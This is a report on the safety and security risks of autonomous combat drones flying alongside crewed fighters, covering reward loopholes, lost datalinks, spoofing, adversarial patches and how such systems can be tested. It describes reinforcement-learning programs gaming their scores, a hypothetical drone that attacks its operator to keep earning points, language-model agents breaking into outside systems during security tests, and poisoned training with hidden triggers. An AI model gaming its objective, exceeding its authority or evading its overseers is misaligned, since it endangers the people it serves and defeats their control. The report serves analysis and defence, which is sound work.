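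Programs trained to fight battles in the strategy game StarCraft II earned points for damaging enemy units. Some units had shields that recovered, and the programs learned to wait and damage the shields again instead of destroying the units. After the researchers closed this loophole, the programs found a way to break the simulator. A drone trained with a similar scoring system might prolong combat near the crewed fighter it was supposed to protect.

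Dharna and colleagues chose their 26 cases because they were surprising, so the collection shows that specification gaming happens but not how often. Researchers noticed these failures, which is some support for the view that testing will catch them. But a drone that wins its fights while passing slightly too close to friendly aircraft might look like a success, which would make its failure harder to spot than a boat circling in a lagoon.

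Designers of air combat software already try to close such loopholes in advance. *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Pursuit-Lock-Launch Missions* (2024) describes a score for a simulated dogfight that gives the final reward only if a missile destroys the opponent, so ramming the opponent doesn't earn it. This removes a reason to ram, but unless another part of the score penalizes collisions, the program has little reason to avoid them.

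### The AlphaDogfight trials

In August 2020, DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, had eight teams' programs fly a simulated F-16 in close-range dogfights. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) reported that Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, beat the other seven teams and then defeated an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. The pilot did not manage to fire a shot.

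Heron's program, Falco, had learned from at least 4 billion training examples, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI’s Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans*. It also had large advantages in the simulator, which gave it perfect information about both aircraft, so it never had to interpret a radar echo or decide whether the other aircraft was an enemy. It didn't have to decide when to fire either, because it inflicted damage by keeping the opponent inside a narrow cone in front of its nose. Banger flew with a virtual-reality headset and replica controls.

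Col. Dan Javorsek, who ran the programme for DARPA, called this a "limited environment". He also said the AI could have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact" in the simulation, according to The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020). That would have been specification gaming of the second type, but Javorsek raised it only as a possibility.

Falco's main tactic was to fly straight at its opponent while firing and turn away at the last moment. In its fights against other programs, it sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*. American training rules forbid pilots to pass within 500 feet of each other or take gunshots at an angle of more than 135 degrees, which rules out head-on attacks. The distance rule prevents accidents in training, but it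 also makes sense in combat, because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very short range may fly into the wreckage.

The contest did not include these limits, which Javorsek said both aircraft "were violating routinely". Banger thought the AI had exploited the habits he had learned from the limits. He was not comfortable steering towards a possible collision.

The scoring helps explain the tactic. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, who built Lockheed Martin's second-placed program, give the formula. An aircraft that held its opponent in the cone at a distance of *d* feet caused damage each second of

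(3000 − *d*) / 2500,

as long as *d* was between 500 and 3,000. The damage rose from nothing at 3,000 feet to its maximum at 500 feet. If two jets approach each other head-on at 200 metres per second each, they cover the last 500 feet in about 0.4 seconds. The highest rate of scoring therefore came just before a possible collision. Pope and colleagues list two ways to lose, which are taking too much damage and descending below 1,000 feet. They do not list a collision.

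Lockheed's team also wrote its own scoring rules for training. Its program switched between three sets of learned behaviour, two of which specialised in shooting. The rules rewarded those two for pointing at the opponent from any direction, and they learned to attack from all sides, including head-on. Only the third set had a penalty for getting too close, which was meant to stop it from overshooting a target it was chasing.

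It is debatable whether Falco's tactic was specification gaming, because the contest allowed it and a real air force might want it. Banger said that he would "love to have" an autonomous aircraft take that shot at an enemy. An uncrewed jet attacking alone puts no pilot on its own side at risk, but if the same software flew beside a crewed fighter, a pass at 100 feet could kill the fighter's pilot. Dharna and colleagues similarly point out that training poker and Diplomacy programs for the highest average result can produce strategies with much smaller safety margins than human experts would accept.

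AlphaDogfight could not show whether a program would attack its own side, because each fight had only two aircraft and both were enemies.

### What the scenario would need in a current drone

Hamilton's scenario could happen in a CCA only if the drone had authority to use its weapons, its mission software was learned and had some way to connect the operator with the vetoes, and no written limit stopped the attack. The American CCAs, as the Air Force describes them, do not meet all of these conditions.

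Learned software has already flown the X-62A, the experimental F-16 also known as VISTA. But *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that work with the aircraft did not include real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative adversaries. The Air Force plans to use F-16s with operational sensors in another project, VENOM. It remains unclear how much the CCAs rely on learned software.

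Weapon authority is the condition the CCAs lack, because the Air Force says a human operator will decide on every weapons release. That rule is a strong protection if it is enforced outside the learned software, so that a missile physically cannot launch without the operator's signal. If engineers only trained the software to follow the rule by subtracting points for violations, the rule would be no stronger than the penalty in Hamilton's story.

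There is no public sign that the drones' software can connect the operator with the vetoes. The programs in the study by Selmonaj and colleagues receive information about their own ammunition and about aircraft, such as position, speed and heading. Their inputs do not include a human operator, so they cannot learn that removing one would help. A CCA's software has to track the crewed fighter, which may carry the operator, but it can do that without identifying the fighter as the source of its orders.

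A milder version of the problem could arise much more easily. Engineers might train a drone to scout in a simulator where the radio signal fades with distance and a simulated pilot sometimes orders the drone to turn back. If the drone can keep earning points beyond radio range, it may learn to drift out of range before the order arrives. The engineers could stop awarding points while the link is down, but the software might then learn to stay very close to the fighter to keep a strong signal, which would raise the risk of a collision.

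Limits written into the drone's software are the best answer to Hamilton's scenario. The War Zone asked why the imaginary drone only lost points for attacking friendly forces when its designers could have blocked such attacks outright, for example by making certain areas off limits. Such a limit works no matter how many points an attack would earn. Hamilton had helped develop Auto-GCAS, which takes control of an F-16 to keep it from hitting the ground.

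But a limit fails if the drone's information is wrong, for example if it mislabels a friendly aircraft or mispredicts its path. The Air Force has published little about which limits its CCAs have.

A drone of the kind the Air Force describes is therefore very unlikely to fire a missile at its operator unless the release system fails or an enemy takes control. It is more plausible that a drone would fly too close to a fighter or show the operator a misleading picture. Either could happen if the score used to train its software fails to penalize that behavior.

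Even a score without gaps would not rule out a drone attacking its own side. Benjamin Boudreaux, a researcher at the think tank RAND, told Stratton and Kehrt of The War Horse that AI operating outside the context of its training "might do completely unintended things".

### Language-model agents that exceeded their authority

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their language-model agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during security tests. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that OpenAI's agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored.

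These incidents make it harder to dismiss Hamilton's reasoning as science fiction, but they apply only partly to flight software. A language model is trained on a vast amount of human writing, so it can draw on knowledge of operators, passwords and tests that its task doesn't mention. It can also write programs and use them to reach other computers. The air combat programs described above choose among actions such as turning, changing speed and firing, and rely only on their inputs and training. They can exploit a badly written score, but they lack the general knowledge to infer that an operator is preventing a higher one. The incidents would be much more relevant if a supplier used a language model to plan a drone's missions.

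## Whether an enemy could disable or misdirect the drones

An enemy can shoot down a CCA like any other aircraft, or interfere with the signals, sensors and software it depends on. Interference may make the drone useless or make it a danger to its own side. Jamming is the easiest method and usually makes the drone useless. Most of the methods that could make it dangerous require more knowledge or access.

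### Jamming the datalink

A jammer transmits noise on the datalink's frequencies so that the drone's receiver cannot pick out the pilot's orders. The enemy needs a powerful transmitter within range but no knowledge of the drone's software.

A drone's radio link to its pilot is harder to jam from far away, because a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance it travels. If the jammer is 20 times as far from the drone as the pilot is, it needs about 400 times the pilot's transmitting power for its signal to be equally strong at the drone's receiver, other things being equal. A drone close to its fighter is therefore hard to jam, but it becomes easier to jam as it flies ahead towards the enemy, where commanders most want to send it.

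To counter jamming, engineers can make the radio hop between frequencies, aim its signal in a narrow beam, or give the drone several links. According to ASDNews' *BBN Technologies unveils autoswitching system that keeps critical data alive* (2026), a research company owned by RTX says it has built a system that reroutes data to the best surviving link without an operator's help. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *GA-ASI, US Air Force demonstrate advanced crewed-uncrewed teaming* reported that General Atomics has shown an F-35 working with an MQ-20 drone through satellites in low orbit. Each additional link makes jamming harder but also gives an intruder another possible way into the network.

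A Pentagon trial in Alaska in June 2025 shows how drones can fail under jamming. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, tested two small one-way attack drones designed to hit targets despite interference. Albon (2025) reported in *Jammed and confused* that one, which does not need satellite navigation, repeatedly failed to find its target and crashed into a hill. The other flew past its target and burned.

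Trent Emeneker, who ran the project, said it was too early to tell how far jamming or software bugs were to blame. Both drones were getting closer to their targets by the end of the four days. The trial supports fast prototyping, because the unit went from asking for proposals to signing contracts in seven months and then found the problems on a test range. It also shows why a maker's claim that its drone can withstand jamming is not enough to justify fielding it.

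### What a drone should do when it loses its link

Whatever lost-link behaviour engineers and planners choose, it gives something to the enemy or adds a danger for the drone's own side.

| Lost-link behaviour | What the enemy gains by jamming | Main danger to the drone's own side |
|---|---|---|
| Fly home | The drone leaves the fight | Friendly air defences may mistake it for an enemy |
| Circle and wait | The drone leaves the fight for a time | It may run short of fuel or drift into another aircraft's path |
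| Keep scouting or acting as a decoy, without firing | The drone's missiles are out of use | The pilot cannot steer it away from a collision |
| Finish an attack that the operator has approved | Little, for that attack | Nobody can call the attack off |
| Choose and attack new targets | Little | Nobody checks the targets |

A drone that flies home whenever it loses its link is easy to defeat. If jamming has a 10% chance of breaking the link in any ten-minute period, the drone's chance of staying for a full hour is 0.9⁶, or 53%. The enemy could therefore send almost half the drones home within an hour without destroying any of them.

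A drone that keeps fighting removes this weakness, but it fights unsupervised while the enemy may also be interfering with its sensors. The Air Force's rule that a human operator decides on weapons release excludes the last choice in the table. The rule does not clearly cover cases where the link fails after the operator approves a shot. A friendly fighter could cross the area seconds later, and the operator could not cancel the order.

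Research programmes have mostly tried to keep the drones working. DARPA's *Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment* describes groups of drones that cope with broken communications under a single supervisor. *Collaborative Autonomy*, from Utah State University's Space Dynamics Laboratory, goes further. It describes software that uses more autonomy as satellite navigation and communications fail, until several drones can carry out missions "without human control".

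RTX, one of the CCA suppliers, says in *Collins Collaborative Mission Autonomy is ready today* that its software has a "bias for action" that keeps missions going in contested environments. This could mean anything from choosing another route to continuing an attack, and the advertisement does not mention lost links.

A drone may be able to keep flying after it loses its connection. In a test over Arizona, an XQ-58A Valkyrie lost connectivity after take-off but still flew semi-autonomously with an F-22 and an F-35, according to Shephard Media's *USAF makes strides in stealthy connectivity, hypersonics and use of AI*. It is unclear whether the drone lost its control link or only the use of the equipment it carried to pass data between the fighters.

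The third choice, in which the drone stays useful but holds its fire, is probably the best compromise for early CCAs. Jamming would still help the enemy, but much less than if every drone returned to base. The drone would first have to move away from the fighter on a path the pilot already knew, because neither could signal a change of plan to the other.

### The Russian S-70 shot down over Ukraine

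On 5 October 2024 a Russian S-70 Okhotnik, a stealth drone as big as a fighter, crashed near Kostiantynivka in eastern Ukraine. Russia designed the S-70 to work with the crewed Su-57, which makes it one of the closest foreign equivalents to a CCA. At more than 20 tonnes, though, it is much heavier than a CCA that commanders would expect to lose.

BBC's *Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine* describes a video of two vapour trails crossing the sky. A new object leaves the lower trail and speeds towards the other, followed by a flash. Ukrainians then found wreckage of the S-70, a Russian stealth drone. Early accounts conflicted. ABC News' *Ukraine downs a Russian warplane and Russia claims gains in the east* relayed a Ukrainian claim to have shot down a crewed Russian aircraft. DefenseMirror's *Russian S-70 “Okhotnik” Heavy Stealth Drone Shot Down Over Ukraine* (2024) gave two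 versions, one involving a missile from a Ukrainian jet and the other involving a faulty datalink and a Russian Su-57.

Most later accounts accept that a Russian fighter fired the missile, though Jennings, in *Ukraine conflict*, cautioned that the video does not show clearly whether the fighter was an Su-57. According to Khomenko, in *British Intelligence Labels Downing of Russia’s “Okhotnik” Drone a Costly Military Blunder*, British Defence Intelligence concluded that Russia had lost control of the drone as it flew west over the front line and had destroyed it to keep it out of Ukrainian hands. This is a reasonable inference, but neither Moscow nor Kyiv had commented officially when the BBC reported the case.

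Nobody outside Russia is known to have established why control failed. Analysts told the BBC that Ukrainian jamming was possible, but a mechanical fault, a broken radio or a software error could also have caused the failure. The OECD's incident database lists the loss as an AI incident, under the title *Russian AI-Controlled Stealth Drone Malfunctions and is Destroyed Over Ukraine* (2024), because the entry classes the S-70 as an AI system. The entry is machine-generated and gives no evidence that AI caused the failure, so the case should not count as an example of AI turning on its own side.

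The case is still relevant to what a drone does when it loses its radio link. If the link failed, either the drone had no working instruction to turn back or something prevented it from following one. Searchers reportedly found the remains of a glide bomb in the wreckage, so the drone may have been armed. The Russian pilot apparently had to choose between destroying his own side's drone and letting Ukraine capture it intact, and Ukrainian engineers got the wreckage anyway. An enemy that recovers a CCA could learn how its sensors and software work, which would make several other kinds of interference easier.

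### False satellite signals

Spoofing means transmitting imitation satellite navigation signals so that a receiver calculates the wrong position. The attacker needs a transmitter that can overpower the real signals, which are very weak by the time they arrive from orbit. Spoofing can be more dangerous than jamming because the drone may not detect the error and may carry out its orders in the wrong place.

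Ukraine's long-range attack drones have shown what can happen when such weapons go off course. Estonian officials blamed Russian jamming and spoofing for a drone that came down in Estonia in August 2025 (The War Zone, *Stray Drone Striking Estonia Highlights Dangers Of Rapidly Expanding Long-Range War*, 2025). In 2026 a Ukrainian drone hit an empty oil tank in Rezekne, Latvia (Meduza, *Ukrainian drones keep straying into Baltic and Finnish airspace*, 2026). On 19 May a fighter from Romania, a NATO member, shot down a Ukrainian drone over southern Estonia, although NATO supports Ukraine (Naharnet, *Europe faces stray Ukrainian drones as Kyiv targets Russian oil exports*).

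The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, noted that only a relatively small number of the hundreds of drones Ukraine had launched towards north-western Russia had strayed. These drones are also much simpler than a CCA and have no pilot nearby who might notice that they are off course.

Spoofing could be especially harmful in formation. If false signals shift the calculated positions of the drone and the fighter by the same amount and in the same direction, the calculated distance between them is still correct. But if the signals shift only the drone's calculated position, by 100 metres, a drone meant to fly 100 metres from the fighter could hit it while its software showed a safe gap.

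A drone can guard against false satellite signals by comparing its satellite position with other sources. An inertial navigation system works out position from the aircraft's own accelerations and turns, so false radio signals do not affect it, although its errors grow with time. The drone can also match camera images of the ground to a map. Military receivers can use encrypted satellite signals, which are much harder to imitate. To avoid collisions, the drone can measure its distance from the fighter directly instead of calculating it from the satellite-derived positions of the two aircraft.

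### Intrusion into the control network

An intruder tries to send the drone orders that it accepts as genuine, or to change the data that the pilot sees. This takes far more than a transmitter, because the attacker has to steal the codes that protect the link, exploit a flaw in the software, or break into equipment on the ground. An intruder could also gain more than a jammer, perhaps by redirecting an armed drone or making a friendly aircraft appear as an enemy on the pilot's display.

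AI systems have the ordinary weaknesses of software. Matt Turek, a senior official at DARPA, said they "inherit all the cyber vulnerabilities" and add new ones, as reported in DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024).

Encryption hides the orders, and authentication lets the drone check that each one came from someone who holds the right key. Neither helps if an intruder has taken over a computer that holds the key. Engineers can limit the damage by separating the weapon-release circuit from the rest of the network. An intruder who controlled the flight path would then not control the missiles, but could still steer the drone into a fighter.

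AI may help defenders find flaws before an enemy does. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reported that competitors' AI systems had found and patched vulnerabilities in open-source software on their own. Attackers can use similar tools, so the benefit depends on whether the air force finds and repairs a flaw first.

### Images designed to fool a classifier

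Learned recognition software can make mistakes that no person would. An attacker can exploit this with an adversarial patch, a printed pattern that a computer has optimised to make the software miss or mislabel an object. Turek gave the example of a sticker that might make a program "misclassify that tank as a school bus".

Two studies from 2026 tested patches against software that finds cars in aerial images. This software, called a detector, gives each object a confidence score between 0 and 1 and usually reports only objects that score above 0.5.

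In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) designed patches with full knowledge of the vehicle detector they were attacking. Digitally adding a patch to car roofs in images lowered the detector's average precision, which reflects both missed cars and false alarms, from 56% to 6%. A random pattern of the same size lowered it to 20%, so part of the effect came from covering the roof.

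They then printed the roof patch at about 1.2 by 0.8 metres and filmed cars in a street from about 40 metres up. The detector's confidence fell to between 20% and 34% of its usual level. Strips placed around the car had reduced confidence most in the digital tests but did worse than the roof patch outdoors, so an attacker cannot rely on digital tests to pick the best pattern for the field.

Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, looked for a defence that needs few training images. They trained a detector on 780 images from a camera above a street. They blacked out the background in part of the training to make the detector rely on the cars' own features, and placed random patches on the cars to get it used to patches. They tested it on 63 other images.

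| Detector | Average confidence with no patch | With a patch designed for the original detector | With a patch designed to beat the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Retrained on local images | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| ARMOR | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

The other defences the researchers tried scored between 0.14 and 0.30 against patches designed to beat them. ARMOR also worked against printed patches on real cars, with an average confidence of 0.75, compared with 0.01 for the original detector. But when the researchers varied their attack, ARMOR's average fell to 0.48, below the usual threshold of 0.5. Even with an average above 0.5, the detector can miss some cars.

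Together, the studies show that patches can work outside a computer and that defences can weaken them without making the detector immune. They are much weaker evidence about air combat, because the cars were civilian, the cameras were close, and Woo and Lee used an older detector, which was also the main one in the ARMOR tests. A CCA would look for aircraft many kilometres away, partly with radar, which a printed colour pattern does not affect.

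An enemy can put deceptive patterns on its own aircraft but would struggle to put them on American fighters, so the drone's most likely mistake is to miss an enemy aircraft. The drone is then useless against that aircraft, and any pilot who relies on it for warning is in danger. To make a friendly fighter look hostile, the enemy would have to corrupt the data the sensors receive or the software that interprets it. Combining radar, infrared and visual data is a sensible defence, because the attacker then has to fool several sensors in the same way at once.

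### Corrupted training data and software

An enemy may also attack a drone's software before it is installed. In data poisoning, an attacker adds misleading examples to the data a program learns from. Biometric Update's *Intel takes the lead on DARPA effort to end machine-learning spoofing* noted that researchers had shown how to slip misleading images into training databases unnoticed. An enemy could also tamper with a software component made by a small supplier.

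To poison a drone's program, an attacker needs access to the data, the code or the people who handle them, possibly years before a war. Crude poisoning makes the program worse at its job, and ordinary tests will probably reveal it. A careful attacker might instead train the program to behave normally until it meets a particular trigger, such as an unusual pattern of signals. Testers who do not know the trigger are unlikely to produce it by chance, so this could be the most dangerous kind of interference, though it could also be one of the hardest to carry out.

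Developers can record where every piece of data and code came from, limit who may change it, and train a second program on separate data to see whether the two programs disagree. They can also attach a digital signature, which proves that a file has not changed since the supplier signed it but gives no protection if the supplier's data were already corrupt.

### What DARPA's programmes have found

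DARPA began a four-year programme called GARD to defend AI against deception, including patches and poisoned data. DARPA's *GARD* sets out the programme's premise that attacks needed less and less knowledge of the target system and were growing stronger against existing defences. Budget documents quoted by DefenseScoop described those defences as "brittle" because researchers had designed them against individual attacks and tested them poorly.

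GARD produced public tools for testing defences against many attacks, and DARPA passed some of its work to the Pentagon's AI office in 2024. Turek described the new defences as state of the art but gave no figures for how well they worked. Two years later, Wang and colleagues recorded low scores for several defences, which suggests that the problem is far from solved.

A later programme, SABER, is meant to find out how much these attacks matter in combat. DARPA states in *SABER* that nobody has practically demonstrated them "in operational settings" and that the risks to battlefield systems therefore "remain largely unknown". Critics of early deployment cannot cite a battle in which a patch defeated a military drone, but supporters also lack evidence that an enemy would fail.

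The SABER programme pays teams to attack military AI as an enemy would. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes a plan of about two years, with nine months of exercises on ground vehicles followed by nine on drones. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages the programme, said that researchers had focused too much on the AI model and neglected the sensors, datalinks and data around it. He has also said that nobody has fully explored how an enemy might combine attacks, for example by cutting the drone off from its supervisor and then feeding it false information.

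BAE Systems received a $3.9 million SABER contract in February 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). Another contractor, Kitware, says the programme covers ground vehicles and rotary-wing aircraft, which leaves out jets such as the CCAs. The programme's measurements will therefore not apply to the CCAs, although its methods may.

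### One flaw in many aircraft

In a common-mode failure, one fault disables or misdirects many systems at once because they share a component. In May 2025, more than a dozen US Navy drone boats stopped during an exercise because they were not following their instructions, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. All of them used Lattice, autonomy software from Anduril, which also makes the YFQ-44A. The idle boats were a possible hazard to other vessels, and crews spent the night towing them ashore (Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* quotes the Journal's account). The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

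No enemy was involved, and the boats could at least stop, whereas a jet that does not accept commands has to keep flying.

To calculate the effect on a fleet, suppose 12 drones go on a mission and any given mission program has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that disables every drone running it.

| Software on the 12 drones | Average number disabled | Chance of losing at least six | Chance of losing all 12 |
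|---|---|---|---|
| The same program on all | 0.6 | 5% | 5% |
| Two independent programs, on six drones each | 0.6 | 9.75% | 0.25% |
| Twelve independent programs | 0.6 | About 0.001% | Practically zero |

The average loss is the same in every case, but a second program makes it more likely that half the drones fail and 20 times less likely that all of them do. Twelve programs would be far too expensive, but two are realistic under the A-GRA standard. The benefit shrinks if both programs contain the same reference code or were trained on the same data.

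These figures describe flaws that appear at random. An enemy that found a flaw the drones share could keep it secret and wait to use it until the most drones were in the air.

Supporters of shared software reply that it is also quicker to repair, because engineers can send one correction to the whole fleet instead of correcting many programs. Anduril makes a similar case for its rapid methods. When a software fault caused a launch tube for its Altius drone to recoil dangerously, the company paused the demonstration, fixed the fault and flew successfully two days later, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. Lattice also remained useful after the failure of May 2025. Sandboxx's *Navy used reconnaissance sea drones to sink 820-foot warship* (2026) reported that Navy drone boats running the software struck a retired warship in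 a 2026 exercise.

The reply is weak for the first days of a war, though strong for a long one. Two days is very fast for a repair, but an air force could lose a decisive battle in that time. The Altius engineers also had the faulty equipment in front of them. After a combat loss, the wreckage may be in enemy territory, and the engineers may not know whether a bug, jamming or an intruder was the cause. The system that delivers repairs to every drone also needs strong protection, because an enemy that gained control of it could send a fault to the whole fleet.

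## Whether testing can show that the drones are safe

Before a war, testers can find common faults resulting from mistaken identity, badly written scores and enemy interference. Rare faults are much harder to find, because an air force would have to fly tens of thousands of realistic engagements to show that a drone almost never attacks its own side. The air force therefore has to rely partly on simulation, mathematical proof and backup systems, all of which depend on assumptions that may not hold in combat.

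### Why learned software is hard to check

Testers cannot try every situation. Suppose they describe a moment in air combat with 20 quantities, such as the positions, speeds and headings of a few aircraft, and each quantity can take only ten values. That makes 10²⁰ combinations, and a computer checking a million of them every second would need about three million years.

With rule-based software, engineers can read the code to decide which situations to test. If a rule tells the drone to turn away from any aircraft within 150 metres, they can test a few distances on either side of 150 and be fairly confident about the rest. Learned software has no rule to read, so good behaviour in one situation is weaker evidence of good behaviour in a similar one. The printed patches that hid cars from a detector show how much a small change in the input can matter.

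Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system was trained or tested in and those it encounters in use. A program tested over the Mojave Desert may encounter sea haze, unfamiliar aircraft and new kinds of jamming over the Pacific. In most uses of AI, such differences arise by accident, but in war an enemy will try to create them.

When engineers retrain a program to correct one behaviour, they may change others, because the same numerical settings affect many behaviours. Strictly, flights made before the update are evidence only about the old version. Engineers can run a standard set of tests on every new version, which shows whether old faults have come back but may miss new ones.

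### How many clean trials it takes

Suppose a drone makes a wrongful attack in a share *p* of its engagements, and that one engagement does not affect the next. The chance of *n* engagements in a row without a wrongful attack is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If testers see *n* clean engagements, they can rule out any value of *p* that would have made this result less than 5% likely. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives, for small *p*,

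*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

To show with 95% confidence that a drone makes fewer than one wrongful attack in 10,000 engagements, testers need about 30,000 trials without a wrongful attack. Statisticians call this calculation the "rule of three". If one wrongful attack occurs, testers need about 47,000 trials in all.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
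|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 |

The limit of 1 in 10,000 is an example, not an Air Force standard. A test unit that flew 20 realistic engagements a day, 250 days a year, would need six years to complete 30,000. If engineers changed the software every month, the unit would never finish testing any one version.

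A drone also has to be much safer than the limit requires to have a good chance of passing. One that makes a wrongful attack once in 20,000 engagements is twice as safe as required, but has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 trials without making one. For a drone that makes a wrongful attack once in 100,000 engagements, the chance is 74%.

By the same calculation, one trial without a failure rules out only failure rates above 95%. The YFQ-44A's missile firing in July 2026 could not, on its own, show how often the system would fail, although Air Force Materiel Command said that it "demonstrates program maturity".

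The trials must also resemble combat. If testers repeat the same head-on approach 30,000 times, they will learn very little about how the drones behave in a crowded sky.

Testers need far fewer trials if a wrongful attack requires two separate mistakes. Suppose the drone has to mislabel a friendly aircraft and the operator then has to approve the shot. Testers could check the drone in 300 trials and the operator in another 300 in which the display wrongly shows friendly aircraft as hostile. If neither made a mistake, each failure rate would probably be below 1 in 100, and the chance of both failures together would be below 1 in 10,000. Testers could be about 90% confident of this, slightly less than if they had tested the drone and operator together in 30,000 trials.

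This shortcut works only if the drone's mistake and its operator's mistake are independent. In the Tornado shootdown, the Patriot's software and its crew both misidentified the jet because its transponder was silent. A CCA's operator may likewise judge the target from the same sensor data that misled the drone.

Supporters of faster deployment can rightly reply that no air force asks a human pilot for 30,000 error-free engagements before letting them carry missiles, and that a standard no weapon could meet would be a poor one. But instructors know a lot about how pilots fail because they have trained thousands of them, and they have no comparable experience with learned software.

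### What simulation adds

Engineers can simulate 30,000 engagements much faster than aircraft can fly them, and can repeat the whole set after each update. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose Pentagon office checks whether weapons work in realistic combat conditions, accepts that simulation is necessary. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) says that live testing across all combat scenarios is "simply not feasible", but that testers must keep comparing simulators with physical tests.

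Simulated trials test a drone only under the conditions that the simulator's programmers included. Suppose they left out a condition that occurs in 1% of real engagements, and the drone attacks wrongly in 10% of those. It would then attack wrongly in at least 1 in 1,000 real engagements, which is ten times the example limit. The drone could still complete a million simulated engagements without a mistake, and running more would not reveal the problem because the simulator leaves out that condition.

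Testers can get more from a simulator by using it to search for the situations where the drone does worst, and then testing those in real flights. The flights test both the drone and the simulator, because a large difference between predicted and actual results shows that the simulator is wrong.

Checking simulators takes money and people. In fiscal year 2025, DOT&E rejected one test plan and one overall test strategy because each had too few resources to validate the simulations. It also asked the Pentagon to invest in a "credible synthetic range capability" for autonomous systems, and to add more aircraft, weapons and electronic emitters to the Joint Simulation Environment, which the Navy and Air Force use for tests they cannot run on their ranges. These requests suggest that existing simulators are not yet good enough to provide most of the evidence for a combat drone.

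### What a mathematical proof can guarantee

A formal proof covers every case that a mathematical model allows, including those nobody has thought to test. For example, a drone might be flying parallel to a fighter at the same speed when the fighter turns towards it with a sideways acceleration *a*. The drone detects the turn after *t* seconds and turns away with a greater acceleration *b*.

Before the drone reacts, the gap shrinks by ½*at*² and the aircraft reach a closing speed of *at*. The drone then needs a further (*at*)² / [2(*b* − *a*)] to bring the closing speed down to zero. Adding the two distances shows that the aircraft cannot collide if the gap at the start is greater than

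*abt*² / [2(*b* − *a*)].

If the fighter turns at 50 metres per second squared and the drone at 70, the drone needs a gap of about 88 metres if it detects the turn after one second, and 350 metres if it detects it after two. This result is certain within the model and requires no flight trials to establish.

The result is certain only if every assumption is correct. If the fighter turns at 60 metres per second squared, the safe gap for a one-second delay rises from 88 metres to 210. If the fighter can turn as hard as the drone and keeps turning, no gap is enough. The model also treats each aircraft as a point and ignores wind and errors in measuring the gap.

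Proofs are harder to obtain for learned software. Researchers can prove some things about small learned programs, such as that a slight change in the input never changes the output by more than a fixed amount, but the difficulty grows quickly with the program's size. The most important requirement, that a drone will not attack a friendly aircraft, is also hard to state mathematically, because "friendly" has to be defined in terms of radar echoes, radio replies and reported positions. The Patriot's software used definitions of this kind to identify missiles, and it classified the Tornado as a missile because the aircraft met one of them.

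### A simple monitor for complex software

Engineers cannot prove much about a large learned program, so they may try to limit what it can do. In run-time assurance, a simple, verified monitor takes over when a complex controller is about to break a safety limit. A monitor on a CCA could use the formula above, measuring the gap to the fighter and turning the drone away before the gap became too small, whatever the learned software commanded.

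Auto-GCAS, which stops fighters from flying into the ground, is an existing example. In Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024), Col. James Valpiani, then commandant of the Air Force Test Pilot School, called it a backup and said pilots still had to watch the terrain.

A monitor can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose the learned software breaks a distance limit on 1 flight in 100, and the monitor fails to step in 1 in every 1,000 times it is needed. Together they break the limit on 1 flight in 100,000. Testers could check the two figures separately with roughly 300 and 3,000 trials without a failure, instead of 300,000 for the two together. As with the drone and its operator, the calculation assumes that failures are independent, so the monitor should have its own sensors. If the software and the monitor rely on the same false position,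 both may be wrong at once.

This approach works best for limits that an aircraft can measure directly, such as height, speed or distance. A monitor cannot stop an attack on a friendly aircraft unless it can recognise that aircraft as friendly, and the complex software may have failed at that same task. The monitor can still enforce indirect limits, for example by blocking any missile launch inside a corridor reserved for returning aircraft.

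Engineers also have to make the monitor act early enough to prevent a collision, but not so early that it keeps pulling the drone out of combat. An enemy pilot who noticed that it acted too early could fly straight at the drone to make it turn away. Finally, an escape manoeuvre may fail if the fault is in the flight autonomy, because the monitor's commands still pass through it.

### Flying learned software in a real fighter

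The X-62A, the Air Force's modified F-16, provides the best public evidence of how machine-learning software behaves in a full-size fighter. AI programs first flew it in early December 2022, less than three years after they began flying simulated F-16s, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023).

In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16 for two weeks. The team began with defensive manoeuvres to build confidence, then moved on to nose-to-nose attacks in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. Defense News reported that the programs in the earlier simulated contests had not learned the safety rules, including those that keep a pilot from overstressing the jet. The flights show that a careful team can take such software from a simulator with few rules to real airspace without an accident.

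Two safety pilots sat in the X-62A and could disconnect the AI at any time. They never had to do so during the dogfights, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). Kohler also reported that the team had made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights.

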